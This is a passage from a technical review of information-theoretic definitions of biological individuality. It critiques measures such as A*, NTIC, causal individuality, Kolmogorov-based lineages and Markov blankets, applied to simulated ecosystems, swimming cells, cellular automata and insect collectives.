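Rajpal and colleagues divide by K to correct for a bias that comes with more variables. Some correction is necessary even with perfect estimates, because A* can never fall when a group grows. Dividing by K also means that, if the averages cover the same species, a group can outscore single species only if it carries more information about its future than its members carry separately.

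It is tempting to conclude that the members must interact, but they needn't. Suppose several poor thermometers hang in the same room. Each reading is the room's temperature plus a new random error, and the errors have four times the variance of the temperatures across many such rooms. The room's temperature stays the same from one reading to the next. If everything follows a normal distribution, the scores are:

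| Thermometers in the group | A* in bits | A* per thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.515 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.855 | 0.043 |

The best group size is six, even though the thermometers don't affect one another. One poor thermometer gives a poor estimate of the temperature, and therefore of its own next reading. Several together give a good estimate of the temperature, and therefore of their next readings. Beyond six, each extra thermometer improves the estimate too little to make up for the division.

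Something similar could happen in the simulated ecosystem. Each run settles into a set of species that persists, and the fluctuating population of any one species is noisy evidence of which set it is. The best size of five or six might then be the number of species whose populations an observer has to count to recognise the community, rather than the number that form a unit. The version with equal interactions doesn't rule this out, because an ecosystem whose species all have the same effects may have no distinct communities.

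Averaging over runs adds to this concern. The model's statistics change as it evolves, so Rajpal and colleagues estimated the information at each generation across their 10,000 runs instead of along a single run. As with the thousand towns, a species can then score well just by being common in some runs and absent from others, even if its population never changes within a run.

### A whole environment in one number

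Colonial individuality (A) would show that the thermometers aren't an individual, because A is 0 once the room's temperature is known. Rajpal and colleagues report that their results also hold for measures that take the environment into account. But they represent the environment by a single number, the total population of all species outside the group. If a predator's population rises by 100 while an unrelated species loses 100, the total doesn't change, although the predator's prey is in much more danger. It is also hard to tell from the total which community a run has settled into, so conditioning on it may remove little of the information the species share.

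Summarizing the environment in this way can lower nC but never raise it. Rajpal and colleagues found that nC was much weaker than A*, and part of this difference may come from the summary. They also found that more information usually flows from the environment to a species or group than the other way. For groups of six, the two flows become nearly equal at mutation rates between 0.04 and 0.05. At those rates the groups keep some nC even as they lose their high A*.

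They also computed integrated information, using a version that corrects the negative values that strongly correlated parts, such as the glued coins, can produce. It peaked near a mutation rate of 0.042. They calculated it between a single species and its environment, but calculating it among the members of a six-species group would have tested more directly whether the group is a unit.

### Two more doubts about the ecosystem scores

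Rajpal and colleagues estimated information with a method that assumes normal distributions. For a single species, the estimate depends only on the correlation r between its present and next population:

−½ log₂(1 − r²).

Populations in this model are often far from normally distributed, because most species are absent most of the time. Suppose a species is either absent or has exactly 100 members, with equal probability, and stays as it is 99% of the time. The true A* is 0.92 bits. The correlation is 0.98, so the formula gives 2.33 bits, more than a variable with two states can carry. The method can also miss information completely, as it does for the parity pair, where it gives zero because the coins' present and next faces are all pairwise uncorrelated. It isn't obvious whether these errors favour groups or single species.

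The way Rajpal and colleagues chose groups may also have affected their averages. They drew their samples from a list that ranks groups by population, starting with the most common species. There are only 1,024 single species, but 17 species can form more than 12,000 groups of six. If the sample came mostly from the top of the list, the average for groups of six would describe a few common species, while the average for single species could include hundreds of rare ones. This can't explain all the results, since single species scored highest at 0.042 and 0.045.

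Rajpal and colleagues also argue that the high group scores imply selection for persistence at the level of groups. The scores alone don't support this, because a group can predict itself well without ever having competed with other groups. The set of species also changes after every reorganization, so the groups don't last. Rajpal and colleagues suggest that selection acts on a pattern of interaction, which might persist, but A* tracks particular species rather than patterns.

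### Swimming cells

*Tetrahymena* is a single-celled organism that swims with tiny hairs and reproduces by dividing in two. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi placed one cell in each of seven shallow chambers 0.8 mm wide and filmed it and its descendants at ten frames a second until the chamber held eight cells. The recordings cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 cells per chamber, or 105 in all.

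The system S is one cell's kinetic energy, calculated as half its squared speed. The environment E is the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber. The researchers computed NTIC separately for the early, middle and last phases of each cell's life. They then sorted the cells into three main classes:

- *coupled*, if the cell's energy is related to that of its siblings and NTIC is above zero;
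- *information-closed*, if it is related to that of its siblings but NTIC is about zero;
- *independent*, if it is unrelated to that of its siblings.

For each cell, the real value counted as "about zero" unless it exceeded 95% of the values from 50 shuffles of the siblings' data.

| Phase of life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent | Mean NTIC in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.51 |
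| middle | 38% | 27% | 28% | 0.03 |
| last | 75% | 13% | 10% | 0.12 |

Ikegami and colleagues interpret this as individuals emerging from a community. Newly divided cells are tied to the collective, some become autonomous midway through their lives while remaining part of it, and the ties partly return before the next division.

### What "information-closed" means here

Their label differs from closure as defined by Bertschinger's group, which requires nC = 0. A cell with an NTIC of zero can still get new information from its siblings, and a non-trivially closed cell would have a positive NTIC and be classed as "coupled".

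Ikegami and colleagues acknowledge and defend the difference. They argue that an autonomous agent should receive information from its surroundings, and that nC = 0 would mean isolation. But the older definition doesn't imply isolation, since the hare's coat has nC = 0 and is closely related to the snow. Their own condition also admits bad cases, such as the coin that someone sets each minute to match a random E, even though the coin determines nothing about itself.

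The cells differ from that coin. In the middle phase, a cell's present energy carried 0.94 bits on average about its next energy, while the average energy of its siblings carried 0.05 bits. Present energy therefore predicts next energy well in every class of cell, and the classes differ by hundredths of a bit. The cutoffs for a significant NTIC ranged from 0.022 to 0.048 bits, and the mean NTIC in the middle phase was about 0.03 bits. A cell counts as information-closed when the test fails to detect a positive NTIC, so a coupled cell with a weak signal could easily end up in that class.

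The 0.94 bits are also less impressive than they sound, because the steps last a fraction of a second and a cell that is swimming fast will usually still be swimming fast half a second later. A drifting boat would also have a positive A*, since its speed now predicts its speed a moment later.

### Coupling or a shared timetable?

*Tetrahymena* cells slow down before they divide and move slowly just afterwards. Sibling cells in these chambers divide at about the same time, so their energies rise and fall together in the early and last phases, when coupling is highest. Seven cells that had never interacted would show the same pattern if they happened to divide at the same time.

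Ikegami and colleagues exclude the early and last phases from their analysis of inheritance because the slow movement confounds it. They keep both phases in the comparison that shows coupling falling from 97% to 38%, although the slow movement is at least as much of a problem there. Shuffling the siblings' data can't show whether siblings interact or just change on the same schedule, because it removes both effects. Comparing each cell with cells of the same age from a different chamber would separate these two explanations much better.

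The time resolution also matters. When the researchers averaged the data over blocks of ten time steps, the mean NTIC in the middle phase rose from 0.03 to 0.12 bits. They describe this as remaining close to zero, though 0.12 bits is also the mean for the last phase at the original resolution, where they class 75% of cells as coupled. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the cutoffs would change with the block size too. The mid-life dip appears at all three resolutions they tabulate.

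### Do closed cells resemble their parents less?

Ikegami and colleagues also compared each cell's distribution of energies in mid-life with its parent's. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The average was 0.173 for the 37 coupled cells, 0.221 for the 27 independent cells and 0.276 for the 26 information-closed cells.

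A Kruskal–Wallis test for any difference among the three classes gave p = 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, although Ikegami and colleagues write that it confirmed a significant difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, coupled and information-closed cells differed significantly (p = 0.041), but the other two pairs did not.

These tests treat the cells as independent, but the cells come from only seven families, and sisters share a parent. In six of the seven chambers, information-closed cells differed more from their parents than coupled cells did. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from nine information-closed cells in two of the chambers. In the other five chambers together, the average difference from the parent was about 0.20 for information-closed cells and 0.17 for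 coupled ones.

Generation could also explain why information-closed cells seem to inherit less faithfully. Daughters of the founding cell differed most from their parent, with an average divergence of 0.313, compared with 0.197 for the last generation. If information-closed cells were more common among the early daughters, their average divergence would be higher even if closure had no effect on inheritance.

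Even a solid result would not fully support Ikegami and colleagues' conclusion that coupling to the community generates behavioural diversity, because the coupled cells are the ones that most resemble their parents and the experiment had no isolated cells for comparison. Across the seven chambers, parents and daughters tended to diverge more where more cells in the last generation were information-closed, but the correlation was weak evidence (r = 0.58, p = 0.17). Ikegami and colleagues present their results as initial support from a single system and say the theory needs tests on others.

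### Testing a search against a known answer

The ecosystem and the chambers are both weak tests because no independent evidence shows that six species form an individual, or that a certain cell became autonomous at a certain minute. Even for cellular automata, whose rules are completely known, Biehl and Kanai wrote in 2020 that there was no accepted method for identifying living structures.

Simulated organisms can avoid this problem because the simulator records which organism is which. Wouter van der Wijngaart used such a record in *Which Structures Carry Information?*. He looks for the structures that carry hereditary information rather than a boundary between system and environment, and he doesn't compute A*, A or nC. But his design would suit the individuality measures well.

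His simulator holds self-copying programs that mutate and multiply in a grid of 36 cells. He removed the labels for organisms, ancestry and mutations from the record, and worked out what caused what by replaying the program with single changes. Then he searched for structures that replicate, vary, and affect what gets built. In one run, the reconstruction found all 706 organisms in the hidden record, using rules he had specified for recognising births and lifetimes.

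Van der Wijngaart also tested the causal role of the programs by giving newborn organisms a different program. The time until the organism first divided matched the inserted program in 95.9% of 4,314 swaps. He then ran the unchanged method on 40 new random seeds. It found a family of information carriers in all 39 runs that produced offspring, and the division time matched the inserted program in 96.2% of 30,422 swaps. The preregistered test still failed, because one of its five predictions failed in two runs. He attributes the failure to his definition of the reference answer, not to the search.

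The main gap is specificity, or whether the method avoids false positives. A control run without mutations still produced a family of carriers at the level of single instructions, because the original program already contained several kinds of instruction.

A similar test for A* would hide the labels, search for the groups of variables with the best scores, and count how many of the 706 organisms those groups match. The test would be hard because one run has 4,752 variables, and because an organism's program occupies different variables once it copies itself into a neighbouring cell.

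### Individuals that move and divide

The scores of Krakauer and colleagues compare a fixed set of variables with the same set one step later. An individual that moves across a grid or splits in two is no longer described by the same variables. The *Tetrahymena* study avoids this problem by using software to track each cell and by counting each daughter as a new system, so the individuals are identified before NTIC is computed.

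Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, follows moving individuals in a simple grid world. Under its parity rule, a cell switches on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern splits into four separate individuals, one moving in each direction, within a number of steps equal to the pattern's side length. They are separate in the sense that changing one has almost no effect on the others.

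For a pattern of 4 by 4 cells, he checked by computer which other 4 by 4 windows contain enough information to reconstruct the original. At nine of the twelve times he tested, there were exactly four such windows, one at each front. After one step there were also four, but they were still clustered together, and at steps 12 and 20 there were sixteen. The work is a proof with small numerical checks rather than an application to data, but it covers division, which A*, A and nC can't represent unless someone redefines S.

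### Bees and ants

Ikegami's group has also studied social insects, though not with these scores. *Spontaneous and information-induced bursting activities in honeybee hives* (Doi, Deng and Ikegami, 2023) analysed the movements of about 1,000 honeybees in five trials. The bees had bursts of synchronized activity, and some "pioneer" bees became active before each burst peaked. Transfer entropy showed information flowing from the pioneers to the other bees. With one step of history, transfer entropy is the same as nC, with the other bees as the system and the pioneers as the environment. However, the pioneers are by definition the bees that move first, so their movements would help predict the others' even if all the bees were responding to the same signal at different speeds. Doi and colleagues have separate evidence, from data and simulations, that physical contact helps cause the bursts.

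Researchers use transfer entropy in this way to trace influence, not to test whether the target is an individual. Other work on collectives has measured how much information a honeybee's waggle dance or an ant's pheromone trail carries about the location of food. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* describes such applications of information theory as "rather sporadic", and applications to individuality are rarer still. The *Tetrahymena* study appears to be the only one to compute NTIC for living organisms in order to classify them as individuals.

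The closest work on ants, *ϵ-Machine and ϵ-Transducer Analysis of Functional Differentiation in Ant Collectives* (Maruyama, Crosscombe and colleagues, 2026), tracked unmarked ants of a species that reproduces by cloning and modelled their behaviour with ε-machines. The ants either clustered with the group or explored alone. A deterministic machine was enough to describe the explorers, but the clustering ants needed machines with random transitions. Genetically similar ants can therefore behave in ways that call for different kinds of model. The analysis takes the single ant as its unit, so it doesn't test whether the ant or the colony is the better candidate for an individual. Testing that with A* would require scoring single ants and whole colonies on the same recordings, and finding a way to compare one ant with hundreds.

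## Must an individual cause its own future, or only predict it?

Suppose a lamp, E, has a 90% chance each minute of keeping its present state, on or off, and a second lamp, S, shows whatever E showed a minute earlier. The next state of S is then the present state of E, and the present state of S is the previous state of E. Successive states of E share 0.531 bits, like successive days in the two-weather town, so the scores are:

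- A* = 0.531, because the present state of S reveals what E was a minute ago, and E has probably not changed since;
- A = 0, because anyone who can see E already knows the next state of S;
- nC = 0.469, the uncertainty that E removes for someone who can see only S.

If you switched S by hand, it would still show E's state a minute later. S has no influence on its own future, and its A* is positive only because its environment persists.

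Bourrat objects to A* because of cases like this one. Krakauer and colleagues say that individuals "propagate" information from the past to the future, and Bourrat takes this to mean that a system's earlier states help to cause its later ones. He calls something "merely a reconstructed entity" if its surroundings keep rebuilding it and its earlier states have no effect on its later ones. Mutual information can't distinguish these cases, because a common cause can produce it as well as a direct one. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives the same reason for testing life and agency with interventions.

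### Setting a state by hand

Bourrat uses the interventionist account of causation, which Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed. On this account, X causes Y if changing X from outside changes Y. Pearl's *do-operator*, written do(s), describes such a change. It sets a variable S to the value s, overriding whatever normally determines S, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

In the one-step model of Krakauer and colleagues, seeing a state and setting it differ in a single term:

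P(s′ | s) = Σₑ P(e | s) P(s′ | s, e)

P(s′ | do(s)) = Σₑ P(e) P(s′ | s, e)

If you see that S is on, you learn something about E, so the first formula uses P(e | s). If you turn S on yourself, you learn nothing about E, so the second uses P(e). For the copying lamp, the chance of being on a minute later is 90% if you see it on, but stays at 50% if you turn it on yourself.

Bourrat defines *causal individuality* as

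Â = I(S′; Ŝ),

where the hat marks a state that someone has set. The table compares it with the older scores for some familiar systems, with the intervention choosing each of the two states half the time.

| System | A* | A | Â |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lamp that copies a slowly changing lamp | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| the coin nobody touches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a lamp on its own timer, alternating with another lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 |
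| a lamp that copies a regularly alternating lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the coin a stranger turns over | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Â distinguishes the lamp with its own timer from the lamp that copies, which A*, A and nC could not do. Â is 1 whether the other lamp, E, has a separate timer or copies S, but I(E′; Ŝ), which Bourrat also uses, distinguishes these two cases. It measures how much control the system has over its environment, and is 0 if the lamps have separate timers and 1 if E copies S.

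### When A can replace Â

Biologists can rarely set the state of a whole colony, so they would like to estimate Â from observation. Bourrat argues that in the one-step model, conditioning on the environment replaces the intervention, so A corresponds to Â, and he therefore prefers A to A*. He adds that A and Â are not equal in general.

A gives the right answer for the copying lamps and the untouched coin, but it fails in two other cases in the table, both of which fit the one-step model. For the coin a stranger turns over, A measures how well the present face predicts the next one when you know the toss, and that prediction is perfect. The formula for do(s) averages over the tosses first, after which the present face doesn't help predict the next one.

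The lamp on its own timer fails because S and E are never on together, so there are no data on what would happen if they were. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, note that researchers can use observations in place of interventions only if all the relevant combinations of states occur.

Bourrat's own example of a failure is a system that affects its future through its environment. Suppose a woman forgets everything overnight, so each evening she writes down her plan for the next day, and the next day she follows the note and makes the same plan again. If the note counts as part of the environment, A is 0, because once you know what the note says, knowing her plan doesn't help you predict her future. But changing her plan before she writes it down would change what she does the next day, so Â is positive. To estimate Â from observations,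 you should not condition on the note, but you would have to condition on the weather if it influenced her plans on both days. You therefore need to know which parts of the environment are common causes and which carry the system's own influence.

### Which states should the intervention set?

Â depends on how often the intervention sets each state. Bourrat lists three options: set every state equally often, set each as often as it occurs in the population, or stay within a normal range. He thinks the choice depends on what you want to explain. The choice can change Â a lot. If 99% of a thousand untouched coins show heads, setting the faces in those proportions gives an Â of 0.08 bits, while setting heads and tails equally often gives 1 bit.

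Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, argue for equal frequencies. They want to measure how flexibly a system responds to its environment. They regard this as a property of the mechanism, so the result shouldn't depend on how the system started or how long someone watched it. They tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, each a row of on/off cells that all follow the same rule. For some rules, the mutual information between a cell's successive states varied considerably with the row's starting state. Their measure didn't vary, because they computed it from the rule alone.

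Yang and colleagues also set the environment to each of its states equally often, which can give rare conditions too much weight. Suppose a coin stays on the same side unless an earthquake tosses it. If earthquakes happen in 1% of minutes, Â is 0.95 bits. If the experimenter causes earthquakes in half of all minutes, Â drops to 0.19 bits.

It is also unclear what it means to set a summary variable. In the town with informative haze, a clear day has a 90% chance of being followed by another dry day, and a hazy day only 50%. Setting the weather to "dry" therefore requires choosing which kind of dry day to make. With dry and wet set equally often, Â is 0.53 bits if the dry days are clear and 0.15 if they are hazy. In the original town, where clear and hazy days were equally likely to be followed by a dry day, both choices give 0.53. An intervention on a summary is thus well defined if the level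 is closed in the strong sense, because every way of producing a summary state then has the same consequences for the summary. Otherwise the result depends on how the state is produced. A biologist could raise an ant colony's weight to 50 grams by adding workers or by adding larvae, and the colony would probably develop differently. Bourrat's S is itself a summary of many smaller variables, so Â has the same problem.

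### Groups that outgrow their scaffold

Bourrat applies Â to evolutionary transitions in individuality, using the ecological scaffolding model that he, Andrew Black and Paul Rainey proposed in 2020. In this model, features of the surroundings hold a group together before its members can do so themselves. For example, cells living in separate puddles at first form groups only because the puddles separate them. If the cells later evolve a way of sticking together, the group can survive without the puddle, and the transition is complete.

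Call a single cell S₁ and the group S₂. Bourrat expects I(E₁′; Ŝ₁) to rise during the transition as the cell gains control over its surroundings, which include the other cells. He then gives two criteria for treating the group as an individual:

- Â(S₂) / H(Ŝ₂) is at least as high as Â(S₁) / H(Ŝ₁) was before the transition;
- Â(S₂) varies little when someone sets the group's environment to different states.

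Dividing by the entropy stops the group from scoring higher just because it has more possible states. The other criterion tests whether the group still needs its scaffold. If the group's Â collapses when the puddle dries up, the transition isn't complete.

These criteria test whether a group can persist independently, but not whether it is one thing. A pair of unrelated coins, left untouched, passes both. One coin scores 1 bit out of 1, the pair scores 2 out of 2, and the environment affects neither. Bourrat acknowledges a related problem, that Â can't distinguish an organism from a tissue or from half an organism. He suggests looking for individuals at the coarsest description for which Â is maximal, but this would also count the two coins as one individual.

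The criterion about the environment also needs a limit on which environments count. A fish would fail it if they included dry land.

### Information flow

Ay, one of the researchers behind the theory of individuality, had already worked on a causal measure, and Bourrat finds it surprising that the 2020 article doesn't use it. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare measuring information flow to tracing the water in a river by adding dye. Flows of water add up, so a little dye shows where the rest is going. Information doesn't add up, so injecting information doesn't reveal how much was flowing before. They therefore calculate the flow from a model of the mechanisms.

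The *information flow* from X to Y measures how much the distribution of Y changes when someone sets X to different values while holding other chosen variables fixed. For example, suppose two lamps alternate, one on while the other is off. Each lamp might be copying the other or inverting its own state. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, and the transfer entropy between the lamps is 0. With the receiving lamp's present state held fixed, the information flow from one lamp to the other is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if they don't.

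For lamps that copy each other, Â depends on the time step. It is 0 over one minute, because the next state of S comes from E, and 1 bit over two minutes, because the state of S passes to E and back.

In another of Ay and Polani's examples, a hidden coin toss sets two variables, S and E, to the same value. S then copies its present state to its next one, so A is 0, but the flow from S to its next state, with E held fixed, is 1 bit. If S instead keeps its state only when it matches E, and otherwise takes a random one, the flow falls to 0.31 bits. The observed behavior is the same in both cases because S and E always match. A causal measure can therefore depend on what would happen in situations that never arise.

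### When two causes work together

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) criticise transfer entropy, which equals nC for one step of history. They say that information flows from X to Y only if it is now in Y and was caused solely by X's past. In their simplest counterexample, the coin a stranger turns over, the transfer entropy from the toss is 1 bit, although the toss alone doesn't supply that bit.

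James and colleagues trace the mistake to the idea that conditioning on a variable only removes its influence, when it also adds synergy. Transfer entropy can also miss an influence. For the lamp that lights when two coins match, the transfer entropy from each coin is 0, although the two coins together determine whether the lamp lights.

They conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure also has this fault, and the example of the turned coin supports the conjecture. The flow from the toss to the next face is 1 bit when the present face is held fixed, and the flow from the present face to the next face is also 1 bit when the toss is held fixed. The two flows total 2 bits, but the next face has an entropy of only 1 bit.

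Â errs in the other direction. It is 0 for the coin, even though changing the present face would have changed the next one. So Â = 0 doesn't prove that a system has no effect on its own future. Interventions distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, but they don't determine how much of a joint effect to attribute to each of two causes. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) uses a later variant called intrinsic transfer entropy, which leaves out the synergy and so attributes the coin's next face to neither source.

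### Gliders that causation can't see

The best argument for prediction comes from a cellular automaton called rule 54, in which gliders travel through a background where each cell repeats a sequence of up to four steps. Lizier and Prokopenko measured the influence of each cell's left-hand neighbour on the cell's next state. On average, the transfer entropy was 0.080 bits and the information flow was 0.523 bits.

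Transfer entropy was high where a glider was passing and close to zero in the background, where a cell's own past already predicts its next state. Information flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders. The same rule operates everywhere, so changing a neighbour can change a cell whether or not a glider is present.

Gliders are the most plausible individuals in this world, and the causal measure doesn't pick them out. Lizier and Prokopenko think a version for larger structures might, but someone would probably have to identify those structures before intervening on them. They recommend using information flow to find which variables affect which, and then transfer entropy to study the patterns that emerge. It seems sensible to combine the two approaches for individuality as well. Prediction could be used to find a candidate, and intervention to check that it contributes to its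 own future.

### Telling exact copies apart

Doubrovinski tries to combine both ideas in one definition, which he applies to a single run of a system instead of an ensemble. He measures information by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

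Information alone isn't enough to tell whether two exact copies are separate individuals, because given one copy, you need only a few bits to describe the other. But you can scratch one copy of a book without marking the other. *Which Structures Carry Information?* likewise argues that finding the same type of structure repeatedly doesn't establish ancestry, and instead traces what each particular structure caused.

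Doubrovinski considers a group of cells at one time, which he calls a window, and every possible way of replacing its contents. He sets a tolerance of k bits and defines two relations between an earlier window and a later one:

- The earlier window *transmits* to the later one if, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the later contents plus at most k more bits are enough to work out what the replacement was. It must also take no more than k bits to locate the later window.
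- The windows are *separated* if, for at least three-quarters of the replacements, the later contents carry at most k bits about the replacement.

A *lineage* is a series of windows, one per time step, that transmits its own changes forward and whose contents change by at most k bits per step. An individual is a group of lineages that can pass changes to one another.

Doubrovinski proves that a criterion of this kind needs both information and intervention. In one of his examples, two identical patterns sit still on a grid whose cells have a second, empty layer. Under one rule nothing moves, and under another the second layer shifts to the right. The two runs look identical because the second layer is empty, so no measure that uses only the run can distinguish the rules. But if you wrote something in the second layer of the left-hand pattern, it would reach the right-hand pattern under the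 second rule only.

In another example, a pattern moves to the right under two different rules. One rule preserves any change to the pattern as it moves. The other compresses each cell's contents to a single bit, which happens to leave the original pattern intact. Interventions make a difference in the same places under both rules, so telling the rules apart requires measuring how much of each change survives. These examples rule out simpler criteria, but they don't show that Doubrovinski's criterion is the right one.

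### Splitting, merging and the ship of Theseus

In Doubrovinski's account, an individual divides when its lineages can no longer pass changes to one another.

Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus. Sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and someone stores the old planks and later builds a second ship from them. He says that a change to any part of the original ship affects both later ships, while changes made after the planks come off affect only one. The original has therefore divided in two, and there is no further fact about which one it "really" is.

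This doesn't quite work for an ordinary ship. A scratch stays with its plank, so it ends up on the rebuilt ship but not the repaired one. The repaired ship stays within the limit on change per step, but after enough repairs it has lost the original's scratches, so it isn't a lineage by Doubrovinski's definition. It would be one if the carpenters copied every scratch onto the new planks. Living bodies copy much of what they replace, so the definition may suit them better than ships.

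Merging is harder to represent. Doubrovinski wants two individuals to fuse when they begin to exchange changes. But his definition groups two lineages at a given time if a change made to one at that time will reach the other by the end of the study. Lineages carry their changes forward, so two that will merge completely next week can already count as one individual today. One of the open problems he lists is to construct a cellular automaton in which individuals provably separate and later rejoin.

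### One square becomes four

Doubrovinski's main theorem is that, under the parity rule, a square pattern q cells wide on an empty grid splits into four individuals by step q.

The proof is easiest to follow for the eastward pattern. Influence travels one cell per step, so only a straight path can carry it s cells east in s steps. The outermost column of the eastward window is therefore an exact copy of the square's own eastern column. The next column in is a copy of the square's next column mixed with effects from the outermost one. Since you already know the outermost column, you can remove its effects, then continue inwards until you have reconstructed the whole square. The same argument works in the other three directions.

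The four windows move apart at the maximum speed of influence, so from step q onwards a change to one never reaches another. At every step from q onwards that is a power of two, each window contains an exact copy of the original. For a square 4 cells wide, the copies appear at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on.

The definition must rule out individuals pieced together from parts. Correctly chosen halves of the eastward and westward windows, taken together, also contain all the information in the original square. Doubrovinski excludes such combinations by requiring a descendant's cells to be connected.

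He also uses the tolerance k to express degrees of individuality. A split that holds over a wide range of tolerances is more robust than one that appears only at a particular value. For the parity rule, the range is about q² bits, the amount of information the square can hold. But the theorem leaves some constants unspecified, and for a small square these could be larger than q², which would make the theorem uninformative.

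No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, which limits its use in a practical measure. But Doubrovinski shows that transmission and separation mostly reduce to counting how many replacements lead to the same later contents. In this form, they are close to Ay and Polani's information flow when every replacement is equally likely and the surroundings are fixed. The information needed to locate a window and the limit on change per step still depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

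A more serious limitation is that the parity rule has no preferred individuals. The theorem holds whatever the square contains, so a blank square on an empty grid also "divides" into four individuals. Doubrovinski proposes an additional test, autonomy, which requires that changes to a window affect its descendant but changes to the cells around the window don't. He proves that under the parity rule this test gives the same result for every window of the same shape, in any run. The result also changes with time. For a 4 by 4 square, a border one cell wide has no effect on the eastward descendant at step 8 but contributes 12 bits at step 9.

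A rule would need something like a self-repairing membrane to pick out some windows and not others. Doubrovinski hasn't found one, and his method of replacing contents at random makes the search harder, because most random replacements would destroy the membrane. Likewise, almost any random rearrangement of a real cell's molecules would kill it. Counting all replacements equally therefore seems a poor choice of intervention distribution for anything alive.

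The work is a preprint. Doubrovinski says that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under his direction. The core of the parity-rule argument is short enough to check by hand, but the more general claims need independent review.

Ancestry also doesn't tell us whether a parent made its offspring. The parity rule copies every pattern, so the square does nothing special. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes a test for self-reproduction that again uses interventions. The parent must contain a code, whose changes the offspring inherit, and a machine, whose changes they don't. The machine must be deducible from the code, and removing the machine must stop the copying. He proves that this test excludes rules that copy everything. The classic self-reproducing machine, which John von Neumann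 designed and Arthur Burks completed, should pass, but Doubrovinski has shown this only under explicit assumptions that he hasn't proved.

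## How do other formal criteria draw the boundary?

Researchers must draw a boundary before they can compute the individuality scores. Others have tried to include the boundary in the definition of an individual, or to define individuals without a fixed boundary.

### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* starts from the idea that anything that persists must be statistically separate from its surroundings. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) sets out the four groups of variables involved. For a bacterium, they might be:

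- external states, such as the sugar in the water;
- sensory states, such as the bacterium's receptors;
- active states, such as its flagella;
- internal states, such as the chemistry inside it.

The sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket, which has to make the inside and the outside independent:

I(internal; external | blanket) = 0.

The blanket condition differs from informational closure, which it resembles, in that it usually concerns the dependence between inside and outside at a single moment, given a third group of variables between them, rather than the prediction of the system's next state.

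Friston also claims that the internal states of a system with a blanket can be read as making approximate inferences about the outside. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) points out that this also requires a stable long-run distribution and a smooth function linking the expected internal state to the expected external state, both given the blanket.

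Blankets can be nested. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes cells that each have their own blanket inside the organism's larger blanket. This fits Krakauer and colleagues' assumption that individuals can contain other individuals.

### A statistical tool or a physical edge?

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this literature treats a tool for reasoning as if it were a physical boundary. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to identify which variables you need to know to infer another one. In the paper's version of a textbook example, a cat or a burglar can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. The blanket of the movement consists of the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the surge. The surge is included because it is a rival explanation for the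 alarm, although it has no effect on the movement and is not part of any physical boundary around it.

Bruineberg and colleagues call Pearl's original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't show that a Friston blanket exists in the world. That conclusion needs philosophical premises that can't be derived from the mathematics.

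*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two kinds of Markov blanket are the same construct, applied to static inference in one case and to systems that change over time in the other. It adds that people can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without claiming anything about what exists. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings. The appeal to modelling concedes a lot for anyone trying to identify individuals, because if a blanket is only a feature of a useful model, they still need a reason to prefer one model to another.

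Researchers also disagree about how common Markov blankets are. Friston expected them to arise wherever forces act over short distances. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues from two standard models that sparse connections aren't enough to produce a blanket in systems out of equilibrium, which include all living things. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gets more variables, though these are "soft" blankets, which separate inside from outside only approximately. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one does little to distinguish an organism from other systems.

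### Looking for blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that blankets are too common to define objects. Every element of a system has a blanket at every moment, so another principle is needed to choose among them. They choose the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. In their model, three hidden summary variables, one for each label, drive the measurements. The object's variable and the environment's variable can influence each other only through the boundary's. An element's label can change over time, but it can't change from object to environment without first changing to boundary. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and improving the summary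 variables. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the best-scoring result.

One test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass motion along by colliding. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, whichever side was moving. It labelled balls as the boundary only during collisions, so the boundary was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, and moving balls were the environment on the left and the object on the right.

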